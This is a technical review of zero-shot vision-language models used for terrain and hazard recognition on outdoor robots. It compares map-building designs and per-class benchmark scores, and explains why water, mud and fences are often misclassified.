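# Zero-shot vision-language models as perception for outdoor robots: how they recognise terrain and hazards, and how they fail

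## Why outdoor robots need to recognise terrain, and what zero-shot models offer

Ground robots now work on farms, building sites and mountain trails, where there are no lane markings to follow. Each robot must keep deciding which ground it can enter without harm. Most carry a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Some developers have added a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images paired with text, which can link a word such as "mud" to the part of a picture that shows mud. They often use it zero-shot, meaning without training it on the task, the site or the robot. If this worked reliably, a robot could avoid hazards such as ponds on its first day at a site nobody had labelled.

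### Why the shape of the ground is not enough

*Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes a legged robot's descent of a 10.1 km hiking trail above Zermatt in the Swiss Alps. The trail ran over gravel, along the edge of a small lake, and past high grass that could hide rocks or steep slopes. The traditional navigation method copes with the gravel but has trouble with the grass and the lake.

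That method uses lidar points to build an elevation map, a grid that stores the height of the ground in each cell, and computes slope, roughness and step height from it. These numbers are a good guide on solid ground. In vegetation, many laser pulses bounce off stalks and leaves before they reach the soil, so the map shows tall plants as high, rough ground. *Improving Zero-shot 3D Semantic Mapping in Offroad with Geometric Priors* (Alamikkotervo and Ojala, 2026) points out that the usual rules then class them as obstacles. *SAFARI* (2026) also raises the problem that grass and a rigid object of the same height are hard to tell apart by shape. In a test reported in *Seeing Through the Grass* (2023), the map from unfiltered lidar points showed a meadow as so blocked that the robot could plan no motion through it.

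Lidar can also make the opposite, worse error of missing a hazard. In *What the Elevation Map Cannot See*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) photographed a box, a bottle, a phone and a water spill on the ground, then looked for them in a lidar map of the same scene. The box was clear, the bottle was hard to distinguish from noise, and the phone and the spill did not appear. *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping for Construction AMRs via Failure-Mode-Aware Fusion* (2026) reports the same problem on building sites with wet mud and freshly ponded concrete, which appear passable in lidar data because they are flat.

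Lidar can fail to detect larger bodies of water. For *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) drove an instrumented car up to flooded roads around Brisbane and found that lidar often returns no reliable points over most of the water. A pond may therefore appear in the map as level ground or as a hole, and the robot's response to a hole depends on whether its software treats holes as free, blocked or unknown. Cameras supply evidence that lidar lacks, but water's appearance changes so much that Malone and colleagues count it as a hard case for image-based detectors too.

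### Traversability

The robot needs to know the ground's traversability, meaning whether this particular robot can cross it and how difficult or risky that would be. *TravKAN* (2026) gives a common working definition for ground vehicles, which is the ability to cross without getting stuck, tipping over or being damaged.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of the concept, treat traversability as a relation between terrain and robot rather than a property of the terrain. Assessing it requires a model of the ground, a model of what the robot can do, and a criterion for how much risk is acceptable. A bush that stops a small rover may not hinder a heavy vehicle. Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, add that traversability also depends on the mission, and conclude that no single label can be correct for every robot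 and every task. At another lake, for example, the Swiss robot could safely have walked across the pastures but was supposed to stay off them because they belonged to farmers.

Whether a robot can cross terrain also depends on properties that a photograph doesn't show directly, such as the depth of a puddle and the firmness of the ground beneath it. *Towards Zero-Shot Terrain Traversability Estimation* (Germann, Mints and Neubert, 2025) gives the example of a forest robot that comes to a puddle. A robot that treats every puddle as safe will eventually drive into deep mud, while one that avoids all water will go through dense undergrowth to get around a shallow puddle on firm ground.

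### Earlier approaches and what they cost at a new site

*Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) sorts existing methods by whether they rely on geometry, appearance, or the vehicle's own interaction with the ground. Geometric rules need no labelled images, so they transfer easily between sites. However, Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026) note in *OWLS* that these rules need careful engineering for each platform. They also handle grass and water poorly, and moving to a new site doesn't fix this.

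Classifiers trained on labelled terrain were one answer to the grass problem. In *Real time Semantic Mapping for Autonomous Off Road Navigation* (2017), Maturana, Chou and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise trail, grass and similar classes from an all-terrain vehicle, and combined its output with a height map. Labelling is slow. The 503 images in *A Fine-Grained Dataset and its Efficient Semantic Segmentation for Unstructured Driving Scenarios* (2021) took about 45 minutes each, or roughly 377 hours in total. Someone must then assign a driving cost to every class by hand, and the classes cover only what the labellers expected the robot to meet.

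Even when a network has been trained on a class, it can fail to recognise it in a new place. Vidanapathirana, Knights and colleagues (2023) tested five image networks in *WildScenes*. The training images happened to show a fence with one horizontal rail, while the test images showed a fence with three. All five networks scored under 1% on fences. The researchers suspect the different design was the cause, which seems the most likely explanation, though fences were also among the rarest classes.

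A robot can also gather its own labels by driving. In *Wild Visual Navigation* (Mattamala, Frey and colleagues, 2024), a person steered a legged robot around a new site while software compared the commanded speed with the speed achieved. Where the two agreed, the ground had given good traction. The software then projected the robot's track back into earlier camera images and trained a small network on those pixels, all in under five minutes. The method is quick, and it measures how well that particular robot moves over the ground. But a person has to steer the robot around the site first, and the track contains only ground that this person thought safe to try, so hazards such as lakes go unlabelled. For everything off the track, the software has no measurement, only an estimate of how unfamiliar the ground looks.

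### Two kinds of vision-language model

A VLM needs none of this on-site preparation because its developers have already trained it on large, general collections of images and text. Two kinds of VLM are relevant here, and they produce different outputs.

One kind scores how well an image, or a region of it, matches a phrase. It has an encoder for images and an encoder for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, a vector, in a shared space. If v is the vector for a patch of ground and t the vector for the phrase "wet mud", the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

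similarity = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

To choose among several phrases, software commonly multiplies each similarity by a constant and applies a function called softmax, which converts the results into shares that add up to one. Alamikkotervo and Ojala used a constant of 100 for two of their models. With that constant, similarities of 0.25 for "grass" and 0.22 for "mud" become shares of about 95% and 5%, so a small gap in similarity looks like near-certainty. The shares are also relative to the phrases on the list, so if "water" is missing, the software still gives a pond one of the other labels.

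Open-vocabulary segmentation applies this kind of scoring to every part of an image, marking the pixels that match whatever phrase a user types instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. OpenSeg and DINO.txt do this by comparing vectors. SAM 3, a more recent model, takes a short phrase and proposes masks (outlined regions), scoring each mask as a whole and every pixel in it.

The other kind of VLM, which includes Gemini and Qwen VL, answers in words. A user can show such a model the puddle, describe the robot's size and ask whether it should cross, and the answer can draw on general knowledge about mud, depth and wheels. The model does not naturally give a precise outline, because its developers trained it to understand images, not to mark pixels. Miki and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds, using one model to name the terrain and rate its risk and a segmenter to find the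 pixels.

### What "zero-shot" excludes

Zero-shot means that nobody has trained or fine-tuned the model on the task, the site or the robot. The model's original training images may well include similar scenes, such as forest trails. The term also applies only to the model, not to the rest of the robot. For example, Miki and colleagues trained their robot's walking and local navigation extensively in simulation.

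People still tune zero-shot systems. They write the prompt, choose any worked examples to include (which, strictly speaking, make the method few-shot), and set the thresholds above which a score counts. Ku and colleagues, whose rover steers by a VLM's score for the word "ground", set a different gain for each VLM and based two distances on the rover's dimensions. On 100 simulated Martian terrains, their rover using SAM 3 reached its goal 60% of the time when the prompt was "ground" and never when it was "area".

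Tuning of this sort can affect the reported results. Alamikkotervo and Ojala chose the weight they give to geometry as the best compromise across the same two datasets on which they report their scores, although most other weights also beat their baseline. Schwaiger and colleagues gave their untrained baseline the single prompt that scored best, "tarmac", to avoid favouring their own method, but a robot at a new site has no labelled data for choosing the best prompt. Zero-shot scores obtained in this way probably somewhat overstate how well a model would initially perform at a new site.

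### Two errors with different costs

A false-safe error marks dangerous ground as safe, so the robot may drive into a lake. A false alarm on safe ground makes the robot stop or take a detour, and it can usually look again from another angle.

False alarms also cause problems, though. *Using Lidar Intensity for Robot Navigation* (2023) describes robots that freeze or oscillate endlessly in front of tall grass they could have walked through. A robot that stops at all tall grass is no use on a pasture, and its operators will be tempted to loosen the threshold, which brings back false-safe errors.

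The errors a VLM can cause depend on what its labels are allowed to change. The construction system in *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping for Construction AMRs via Failure-Mode-Aware Fusion* lets camera labels correct the lidar map in two ways. They can add a hazard on flat ground, such as wet mud, where a mistaken label causes a false alarm. They can also remove an obstacle that lidar wrongly detects on a slope or behind a speed bump, where a mistaken label may mark dangerous ground as safe. The system limits both corrections to known lidar failures and uses lidar as the main safety estimate everywhere else.

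Standard scores do not always distinguish between the two errors. Suppose a pond covers 20 of a map's 200 cells. Detector A marks 28 cells as water, 16 of them correctly. Detector B marks 10 cells, all of them correctly.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pond cells missed (false-safe) | 4 | 10 |
| Dry cells marked as water (false alarms) | 12 | 0 |
| Precision | 16/28 = 57% | 10/10 = 100% |
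| Recall | 16/20 = 80% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Intersection over union | 16/32 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Cells labelled correctly | 184/200 = 92% | 190/200 = 95% |

Precision is the share of marked cells that are pond, and recall is the share of the pond that the detector marked. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between the marked and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The two detectors have the same IoU, and B has higher plain accuracy even though it leaves half the pond unmarked, so the robot could drive into it. For a hazard, recall is the metric that tracks false-safe errors.

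Most terrain studies report mIoU, the mean of IoU over all classes, which can hide poor results on individual classes. Jiang, Osteen and colleagues (2020), in *RELLIS-3D Dataset*, trained a network that reached an mIoU of 52.9% on off-road images but an IoU under 1% on deep water. The measure also treats all confusions alike, so confusing grass with bush counts in the same way as confusing a puddle with a lake.

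Many of the published scores come from three off-road datasets. RUGD (Wigness, Eum and colleagues, 2019, *A RUGD Dataset for Autonomous Navigation and Visual Perception*) has over 7,000 labelled video frames from a small robot in unstructured terrain. RELLIS-3D has 6,235 labelled images and 13,556 labelled lidar scans in 20 classes, from three unpaved trails on a Texas campus. WildScenes has 9,306 images and 12,148 lidar submaps from 21 km of walking in two Australian forests, with repeat visits after six months.

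All three record what the ground is, but not whether a given robot could cross it. Bad weather is also scarce. In *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Min, Mei and colleagues (2025) list RUGD and RELLIS-3D as having no extreme weather. They collected a larger dataset, ORAD-3D, with more than half of its 57,808 frames in rain, fog or snow.

### From image to constraint

A label on a picture does not yet keep a robot out of the water. Several steps lie between the two:

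1. The model names the terrain and objects in the image.
2. A rule or a second model judges whether this robot can cross what the first one named.
3. Software finds the matching pixels and places them on a hazard map, a grid of the ground around the robot in which each cell holds a risk or cost.
4. A confidence score, compared with a threshold, settles whether the system acts on the label.
5. The controller limits the robot's motion so that it keeps satisfying a safety constraint, such as staying out of every marked cell.

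If an earlier step puts a pond in the wrong place or mistakes it for a path, the robot can end up in the pond even when the last step works perfectly.

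## How an image becomes a hazard map

Developers have four main ways of turning a camera image into something a robot can plan with. The methods differ mostly in how much of the spatial work the VLM does.

| Design | What the VLM receives | What it returns | What other software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity scoring | An image and one or more phrases | A score for every pixel | Projects the scores onto the ground and plans a route |
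| Labels with risk values | An image and a description of the robot | Names of terrain and objects, each with a risk | Finds the matching pixels, builds the map and plans |
| Numbered regions | An image divided into numbered regions | The numbers of the drivable regions | Divides the image, builds the map and plans |
| Choosing or drawing a path | An image, often with candidate paths drawn on it | The number of one path, or a list of pixel coordinates | Proposes the candidates and follows the path |

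### Scoring every pixel against a phrase

In the first design, software computes the cosine similarity between each small patch of the picture and each phrase. If there are several phrases, a temperature-scaled softmax turns a patch's similarities s₁, s₂, … into shares:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

A low temperature τ gives the best match nearly all of the total, while a high one makes the shares more even. Multiplying the similarities by 100, as Alamikkotervo and Ojala did, is the same as setting τ to 0.01. The software then projects the shares onto the ground to fill the map's cells.

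Ku and colleagues simplified this for their rover system, OWLS. It uses a single phrase ("drivable ground" on a physical rover, "ground" in simulation), so softmax would have no alternatives to compare. The score is instead the probability, from 0 to 1, that a pixel belongs to the mask for that phrase. OWLS turns these scores into a route in three steps:

1. It places the scores on a grid that covers 8 m by 8 m in front of the rover, in cells of 1.25 cm. OWLS has no lidar or depth camera, so it assumes flat ground and uses the camera's position and angle to work out where each cell appears in the image.
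2. It adapts the grid to the rover. One filter, with a radius of 19 cm, erases low-scoring patches small enough to drive over. Another surrounds the remaining ones with a safety margin, which is 0.5 m for a small rover and 2.15 m for a simulated version of Perseverance, NASA's Mars rover.
3. It converts each cell's score V into a speed, c = sV + 0.1, and plans the route that takes the least time. The gain s is 8 or 16, depending on the VLM.

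Because of the added 0.1, OWLS never closes a cell completely. With a gain of 8, a cell that scores 1 has a speed of 8.1 and a cell that scores 0 has a speed of 0.1, so the planner accepts a detour up to 81 times as long as the bad stretch. The ratio shrinks when the VLM's scores are low. With SAM 3, the highest score in a typical simulated lunar frame was about 0.1, which gives good ground a speed of 1.7 even with the gain of 16. Ignoring the safety margin, the rover would then detour at most 8.5 m to avoid a zero-scoring ditch half a metre wide. If the way round were longer, it would drive into the ditch.

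On the physical rover, with five trials per setting, OWLS completed every run past static obstacles, both in a hallway and in a field of grass, dirt and bushes. With moving obstacles, it completed four of five runs indoors and two of five outdoors. These runs used Grounded SAM 2, which combines a text-driven detector with a segmenter. When Ku and colleagues instead used only cosine similarity between a text vector and image patches from the DINOv3 model, the rover completed none of the 20 runs. At least with this model, similarity to a phrase was too weak a signal to steer by. The similarities covered only about a seventh of the range that the researchers got when they used a patch of the ground ahead as the query, and rescaling each frame magnified these small differences.

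In simulation, the rover had to reach a point 10 m away on 100 unseen Martian terrains and 100 unseen lunar ones. It succeeded on 58% to 60% of the Martian terrains and 75% to 77% of the lunar ones, depending on the VLM. NoMaD, a navigation model trained on recorded robot drives, succeeded on 23% and 35% respectively, although its network had no input for the goal. The test did not count collisions, so a rover could scrape a rock, keep going and still succeed. The most common failure observed came from the lack of memory. OWLS builds a new grid from every image, so a rock disappears from the grid as soon as it leaves the camera's view.

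The researchers also changed the prompt from "ground" to "rocks", which should send the rover towards the hazards. With Grounded SAM 2, the success rate on Mars fell from 58% to 10%, so the prompt does affect where the rover goes. On the Moon it fell only from 75% to 71%. Most lunar frames contained no rocks, and the model labelled the bare surface as rocks instead. A high score for a phrase is therefore weak evidence that the object it names is in the image.

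### Labels with risk values

A single score for "ground" also gives no reason for a low value, which could mean a lake, a wall or tall grass. The system that Miki and colleagues took down the trail above Zermatt, called ROAM (Robust Open-world Autonomous Mobility), uses labels instead, in four steps:

1. Every 10 seconds, ROAM sends images from the front and rear cameras to a VLM (GPT-4 with vision in the field trials), along with a prompt that describes the robot. The VLM returns about five to ten labels. Each has a risk from 0 to 1, a value for whether a foot can step there, and a value for how desirable the area is as a route.
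2. Six times a second, an open-vocabulary segmenter takes the latest labels, plus an extra one called "other", and computes the probability of each label at every pixel.
3. The software multiplies each label's probability by its risk and adds up the products, which gives a risk for every pixel. It does the same for the other two values.
4. The mapping software projects the results onto an elevation map that covers 8 m by 8 m in 4 cm cells, with a separate layer for each value.

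The prompt has to suit the segmenter as well as the VLM. Early prompts produced labels such as "left road", but the segmenter identifies things by kind, not position, so the researchers banned directional words. They also included the VLM's last three notes about the situation in each new prompt. Without these notes, the VLM rated a path as riskier when it read a construction sign, then lowered the rating once the sign was out of view.

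Letting the VLM choose the labels seems worthwhile. When Miki and colleagues replaced its labels with a fixed table of 55 classes and risks, overlap with the reference maps (IoU) fell from 0.827 to 0.665 on 372 simulated scenes and from 0.904 to 0.612 on 12 photographs with warning signs.

A single frame shows how labels become costs. Suppose the image contains a gravel path between a meadow and a lake. The VLM returns risks of 0.1 for path, 0.5 for grass and 1.0 for lake, which are the values in Miki and colleagues' own example, and the software sets "other" to 1.0. The remaining numbers here are invented. At the shallow edge of the lake, the segmenter gives one pixel raw scores of 2.5 for path, 0.7 for grass, 1.6 for lake and 0 for other. With τ = 1, softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05. The risk is then:

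0.1 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 1.0 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.41

The same sum for three other pixels gives the rest of this table:

| Pixel | Path | Grass | Lake | Other | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the path | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Meadow | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Open lake | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Shallow edge of the lake | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

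When the mapping software writes these values into the cells below, the shallow water gets a lower risk than the meadow, even though the VLM named the lake and gave it the highest possible risk. A planner that minimises risk would take the robot through the water to avoid the meadow. The risk also depends on the temperature: from the same raw scores, the shallow water gets 0.24 at τ = 0.5 and 0.53 at τ = 2. ROAM ran into this problem on another hike, when the segmenter failed to outline a shallow lake edge and an operator had to step in.

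Two neural networks use the finished map, one to choose the route and the other to place the feet. Training penalised them for entering risky areas or stepping on forbidden ground, so they have learned to avoid both, but no fixed rule prevents them from doing either. The map labels unrecognised things "other", which has the maximum risk but also counts as fully steppable, so the route avoids an unknown object while the foot controller treats it as safe to stand on.

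### Numbered regions

The segmenter gets the lake edge wrong because it has to find a region from a word. Another design divides the image into regions first. *Visual Prompt Based Reasoning for Offroad Mapping and Navigation Using Multimodal LLMs* (Nasser, Abdel Madjid and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM 2, SAM 3's predecessor, to outline whatever lies at a given point without identifying it. The software prompts SAM 2 with a grid of points, merges masks that overlap strongly, discards small ones and prints a number on each of the rest. The VLM receives the numbered image, usually next to the original, with a list of drivable surfaces such as dirt, sand and gravel, and returns only the numbers of the drivable regions. The software then uses depth data to place those regions on a grid, marking drivable cells with 0 and everything else with 1. SAM 2 tracks the drivable area from frame to frame,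 and the software prompts the VLM again only when SAM 2 loses the area.

The VLM only selects from existing masks, so it doesn't have to draw any boundaries, but it also can't correct a bad one. If one mask covers both a trail and the ditch beside it, selecting that mask sends the robot towards the ditch, and leaving it out stops the robot from using the trail.

Nasser and colleagues compared five VLMs on images from a simulated off-road course. GPT-5 Mini did best, with an mIoU of 0.727, but took about 12 seconds per image. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.557 in 4 seconds, and three small models that ran locally scored between 0.436 and 0.515 in under a second. The researchers made the reference answers by clicking on masks from the same SAM 2 process, so the scores measure how well each VLM picked regions but don't reflect any errors in the outlines.

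They then tested the method on real photographs with independent labels, where it could be compared with PathFormer, a network trained to detect off-road trails:

| Dataset | Numbered regions (IoU) | PathFormer (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| ORFD | 0.914 | 0.793 |
| RUGD | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| O2DTD | 0.352 | 0.897 |
| Average | 0.691 | 0.778 |

The researchers attribute the collapse on O2DTD to low-resolution images that show few distinguishing features of the drivable area. Because the VLM's answers varied from run to run, the RUGD figure of 0.806 is the best of five runs, and a robot would probably score lower in practice.

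In simulated driving, the vehicle reached two of the three goals in all five attempts. On the way to the third, it got stuck because the VLM had not identified ditches as obstacles and the vehicle lacked the momentum to cross them. From a starting point farther back, it reached the third goal in two of five attempts. Missing a ditch is a false-safe error, but it would barely lower an IoU score because a ditch takes up few pixels in an image that is mostly trail.

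### Choosing or drawing a path

The fourth design chooses a path directly. *VL-TGS* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network trained on lidar data to propose several paths, each about 10 m long, over ground whose shape looks passable. It draws the paths on the camera image and numbers them, starting with the one that ends closest to the goal. GPT-4V, prompted to stay on pavements and avoid curbs, then picks one. Only this choice is zero-shot, since the network that proposes the paths needs training.

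The paths VL-TGS chose beside flower beds, along curbs and at crosswalks were on average 87% to 90% on traversable ground. Around a blind corner the figure was 78%, compared with 88% for a rival method, CoNVOI. In a single outdoor run of about 100 m per method, a person had to rescue the robot 4 times with VL-TGS, 6 times with NoMaD and 13 times with CoNVOI. One run each is too few to rank the methods reliably, but even four rescues in 100 m is a lot.

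The VLM can choose a good path only if it is offered one. When Song and colleagues replaced the trained network's proposals with random straight lines, often none of the candidates was any good. Their prompt also told the VLM to pick exactly one path, so it could not reject them all. And because this design produces a path but no map, the controller receives no information from the VLM about areas to avoid, such as a flower bed. If the robot has to swerve around a pedestrian, the VLM's output does not keep it out of the flowers.

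A VLM can also draw a path as a list of pixel coordinates. *NaviTrace* (Windecker, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested eight VLMs this way on 1,000 photographs, with separate tasks for a pedestrian, a legged robot, a wheeled robot and a cyclist. The score combines the distance from a human-drawn path, the gap between the two end points, and a penalty for crossing unsuitable areas. A perfect path scores 100, and a vertical line up the middle of the image scores 0. Some models scored below zero, and all did worse than people. Windecker and colleagues attribute this gap to trouble locating things in the image, including the goal.

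### A comparison on 27 scenes

Miki and colleagues compared three of these approaches on the same photographs: labels with risk values, choosing among marks drawn on the image, and drawing coordinates. They outlined the safe and preferred areas by hand in 30 indoor and outdoor scenes, then measured what share of each method's path pixels fell inside those areas. For ROAM, the standard A* planner searched the risk image for the lowest-risk route to the goal. They excluded three scenes for every method because the mark-choosing software produced no output on them.

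| Method | Share of path pixels in safe areas | Share in preferred areas | Paths that ended near the goal (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAM's labels plus A* | 0.991 | 0.868 | 27 |
| Straight line to the goal | 0.900 | 0.550 | 27 |
| VLM chooses marks along candidate paths, placed only on ground that ROAM found navigable | 0.880 | 0.519 | 3 |
| VLM chooses marks along candidate paths, placed anywhere | 0.639 | 0.302 | 3 |
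| VLM writes coordinates from an instruction | 0.714 | 0.398 | 5 |
| VLM writes coordinates towards a given goal | 0.670 | 0.363 | 3 |

The paths the VLM drew were less safe than a straight line drawn without using the image. Even when the prompt included the goal's coordinates, only 3 of 27 paths ended near it. In ROAM, by contrast, the path stayed almost entirely on safe ground, even though a VLM again supplied all the knowledge about which terrain was risky. The most likely explanation is that the VLM recognised what was in the scene well enough but could not turn that knowledge into positions. Limiting the marks to navigable ground raised the safe share from 0.639 to 0.880, which fits this explanation. NaviTrace also supports it, but the two studies share several researchers, so their evidence is not fully independent.

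ROAM's 27 out of 27 is little evidence about the VLM, because A* and the straight line are both given the goal and always end there. The 0.991 is the share of path pixels that were safe, pooled across all the scenes, not the share of paths that were safe. The unsafe 0.9% could be one path that runs well into a lake or several that clip its edge. Miki and colleagues count any entry into an unsafe area as a total failure, because it could end a real mission, but the pooled share does not show how many paths entered one.

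Testing on still images also leaves out most of the robot. A* replaced ROAM's trained navigation network, which needs a live elevation map and the robot's own motion data. The test therefore does not show whether the risk ends up in the right cell on the ground, or what happens when the labels are several seconds old. Pixels are also a poor measure of distance, because one near the horizon covers far more ground than one at the robot's feet. Some of these omissions may make the drawn paths look worse than they would be in use. A moving robot follows only the first few metres before it plans again, so it could correct errors farther along the path. VLMs are also getting better at spatial tasks. Miki and colleagues found that newer Gemini models estimated stair height more accurately than an older one, so the gap between the designs may already be smaller.

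### Using the VLM less often

All these systems have to cope with slow VLMs, and several reuse earlier answers to do so. *ZeST* (Gummadi, Gasparino and colleagues, 2025) extends the numbered-region design by having GPT-4o give each region a traversability value instead of a yes or no. The software adds these values to a persistent map that reaches 10 m ahead, so the robot can keep driving with this map while it waits for the next answer.

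Answers about the same place vary, so Gummadi and colleagues treat each one as a noisy measurement. If a cell starts at a value γ₀ with weight κ₀, and n answers have an average of x̄, the new estimate is:

γ = (κ₀γ₀ + n x̄) / (κ₀ + n)

A cell that starts at 0.5 with a weight of 1 moves to 0.82 after four answers that average 0.9. The map also records how much the answers varied and how many there were. The planner uses an estimate based on the worst part of that spread, and the robot slows down where it has few answers. The robot reached its goal in all 10 indoor runs and all 5 runs in a forest-like area, while NoMaD succeeded in 5 indoors and 3 in the forest-like area.

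The formula assumes that errors vary between answers and so average out. That is reasonable for random variation, but a VLM may well make the same mistake every time it sees the same mud. The map's uncertainty would then fall with each answer even though the value was wrong, and the robot would speed up.

*CATNAV* (Potnis, Affonso et al., 2026) reuses answers between places that look alike. The system uses labels and risk values, and in a later step the VLM chooses among drawn paths. Before requesting new labels, the system converts the whole camera image into a vector and measures its distance to the vectors of earlier images. If the nearest is within 0.55, the system averages the risk tables of the five most similar scenes instead of querying the VLM. For unit vectors, that distance corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.85.

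This cut the rate of scene queries by 85.7%, from 0.042 to 0.006 per second, compared with a threshold so strict that almost every frame counted as new. The total number of VLM calls fell by less, from 420 to 166 over roughly two hours of driving, because the path-choosing step still needed 157. The prompt for that step, unlike the VL-TGS prompt, lets the VLM answer "none" when it sees no safe path. With the cache on, the robot reached its goal in 68% of 50 runs, against 58% for OmniVLA, a model trained to drive directly from images and instructions. Potnis and colleagues compared the cache settings only by queries and delay, so their results don't show how many hazards the cache caused the robot to miss.

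A small new hazard, such as a puddle on a familiar path, barely changes the image as a whole, so the software may reuse a risk table that has no entry for it. The result then depends on the value a system gives to ground it can't label. ROAM gives "other" the maximum risk, and Nasser and colleagues' grid blocks every region the VLM didn't pick, so in both systems a pixel that matches no label causes a false alarm. CATNAV gives such a pixel a cost of zero, so the robot would walk into the puddle.

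## Naming the terrain: which classes are confused, and why

When a map rates traversability by label, a pond that the model labels as grass gets the same rating as grass. Such mistakes are much more common for some classes than others. Zero-shot models recognise grass fairly well, but in a detailed test on natural terrain, all four models scored zero on water.

### Scores class by class

Alamikkotervo and Ojala ran that test on three general-purpose models (SAM 3, OpenSeg and DINOv2.txt) and on OTAS, which Schwaiger, Thalhammer and colleagues designed for outdoor scenes and described in *OTAS* (2025). They prompted each model with every class name in the dataset and transferred its scores from the image to the lidar points that fell on the same pixels. They then merged the points into a map of 20 cm cubes, giving each cube its most common label. They kept only points within 25 m and left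 out sky, people, vehicles and vague classes such as "object". On RELLIS-3D, 13 classes remained. The scores are IoU in percent, except in the last row:

| Class | SAM 3 | OpenSeg | DINOv2.txt | OTAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 73.4 | 77.3 | 65.5 | 68.7 |
| Tree | 68.8 | 24.9 | 19.2 | 70.8 |
| Barrier | 68.7 | 41.1 | 18.7 | 5.2 |
| Concrete | 42.7 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 36.6 |
| Mud | 30.2 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
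| Puddle | 28.5 | 22.4 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Rubble | 27.1 | 25.3 | 37.0 | 22.6 |
| Log | 12.1 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 0.1 |
| Bush | 7.2 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 9.6 |
| Fence | 5.8 | 22.8 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Pole | 0.3 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Asphalt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Water | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all classes (mIoU) | 28.1 | 21.5 | 21.0 | 20.1 |
| Accuracy | 73.9 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 69.6 |

SAM 3 has the best mean score, but it isn't the best model for every hazard. OpenSeg scores four times as high on fences. SAM 3 and OTAS find trees but few bushes, while OpenSeg and DINOv2.txt do better on bushes than on trees. This is probably because "tree" and "bush" can both describe the same plants, and each model separates the two classes differently.

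The zeros also differ in importance. Most of the models probably labelled asphalt as concrete, a mistake that would make no difference to a robot. Failing to recognise water could lead a robot to drive into a lake.

On the forest trails of WildScenes, SAM 3 did better, with an accuracy of 80.5% and an mIoU of 47.9% over 11 classes. OpenSeg reached 73.9% and 27.0%. DINOv2.txt and OTAS labelled fewer than a quarter of the points correctly, and OTAS scored only 0.4% on tree foliage, one of the most common classes.

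Scores for the same class also changed sharply between the two datasets. SAM 3 scored 5.8% on fences in RELLIS-3D and 48.3% in WildScenes, while its score on mud fell from 30.2% to 0.0%. Poor visibility may explain part of the difference for fences, since Jiang and colleagues show a RELLIS-3D fence that stands behind bushes and is very hard to see in the image. A good score at one site is weak evidence of how the model will do at another. WildScenes has no lidar labels for water, so the zeros on RELLIS-3D are the only water results in this test.

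### How high accuracy can hide a missed pond

Accuracy counts points, and most points belong to a few common classes. In RELLIS-3D, grass, trees and bushes make up 80% of the labelled lidar points. The following invented scene has 10,000 points, and the model labels the whole pond as grass:

| True class | Points | Labelled correctly | Wrong labels | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 7,000 | 6,800 | 200 as mud | 92.5% |
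| Tree | 2,500 | 2,400 | 100 as grass | 96.0% |
| Mud | 400 | 250 | 150 as grass | 41.7% |
| Water | 100 | 0 | 100 as grass | 0.0% |

The model's accuracy is 94.5% and its mIoU is 57.5%. If it named the pond correctly, accuracy would rise to 95.5% and mIoU to 82.9%. So mIoU is much more sensitive than accuracy to a rare hazard, though missing all the asphalt in a scene could lower mIoU just as much.

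Because IoU doesn't separate missed water from false alarms, even a zero is ambiguous, and Alamikkotervo and Ojala don't report recall.

Missed water is a more likely explanation for the 0.0% IoU than false alarms. If a model had found all the water, false alarms would have to outnumber true water points by about 2,000 to 1 for the score to round to 0.0%. But lidar gets few returns from water, so the score may rest on a small number of points.

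### Why natural terrain is hard to name

Alamikkotervo and Ojala attribute much of the confusion to training data, which consists mainly of structured scenes with clear objects. Schwaiger and colleagues similarly say that grass and roads are rare in typical image-text datasets and often labelled inconsistently. They add that many segmenters are biased towards separate objects, such as cars or chairs, over areas with no outline of their own, such as meadows.

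*SAM 3* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, similarly reports that without extra training, SAM 3 has trouble with fine distinctions in unfamiliar domains, such as telling apart types of aircraft. The model improves quickly after fine-tuning on a few labelled images, which supports the idea that missing examples are part of the problem.

The second cause is that many natural classes have no clear boundary, which more examples would not change. Choi and An (2025), in *Terrain-Enhanced Resolution-aware Refinement Attention for Off-Road Segmentation*, give the examples of grass thinning into sparse vegetation and wet soil turning into shallow water. People disagree about such boundaries too. Vidanapathirana and colleagues, who point out that mud is simply wet dirt, compared the labels that annotators had given the same lidar point in different images. Even after one annotator had spent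 about 250 hours making the labels consistent, a large proportion of the mud points were also labelled "dirt" in some images.

Some of a model's apparent errors on mud may therefore be errors in the reference labels. Mud is also rare in WildScenes, which has roughly 1,000 dirt points for every mud point. A model that labels 0.1% of the dirt as mud therefore produces as many false alarms as there are true mud points. Even if it also found all the mud, its IoU would be only 50%. This imbalance probably contributes to SAM 3's score of zero on mud.

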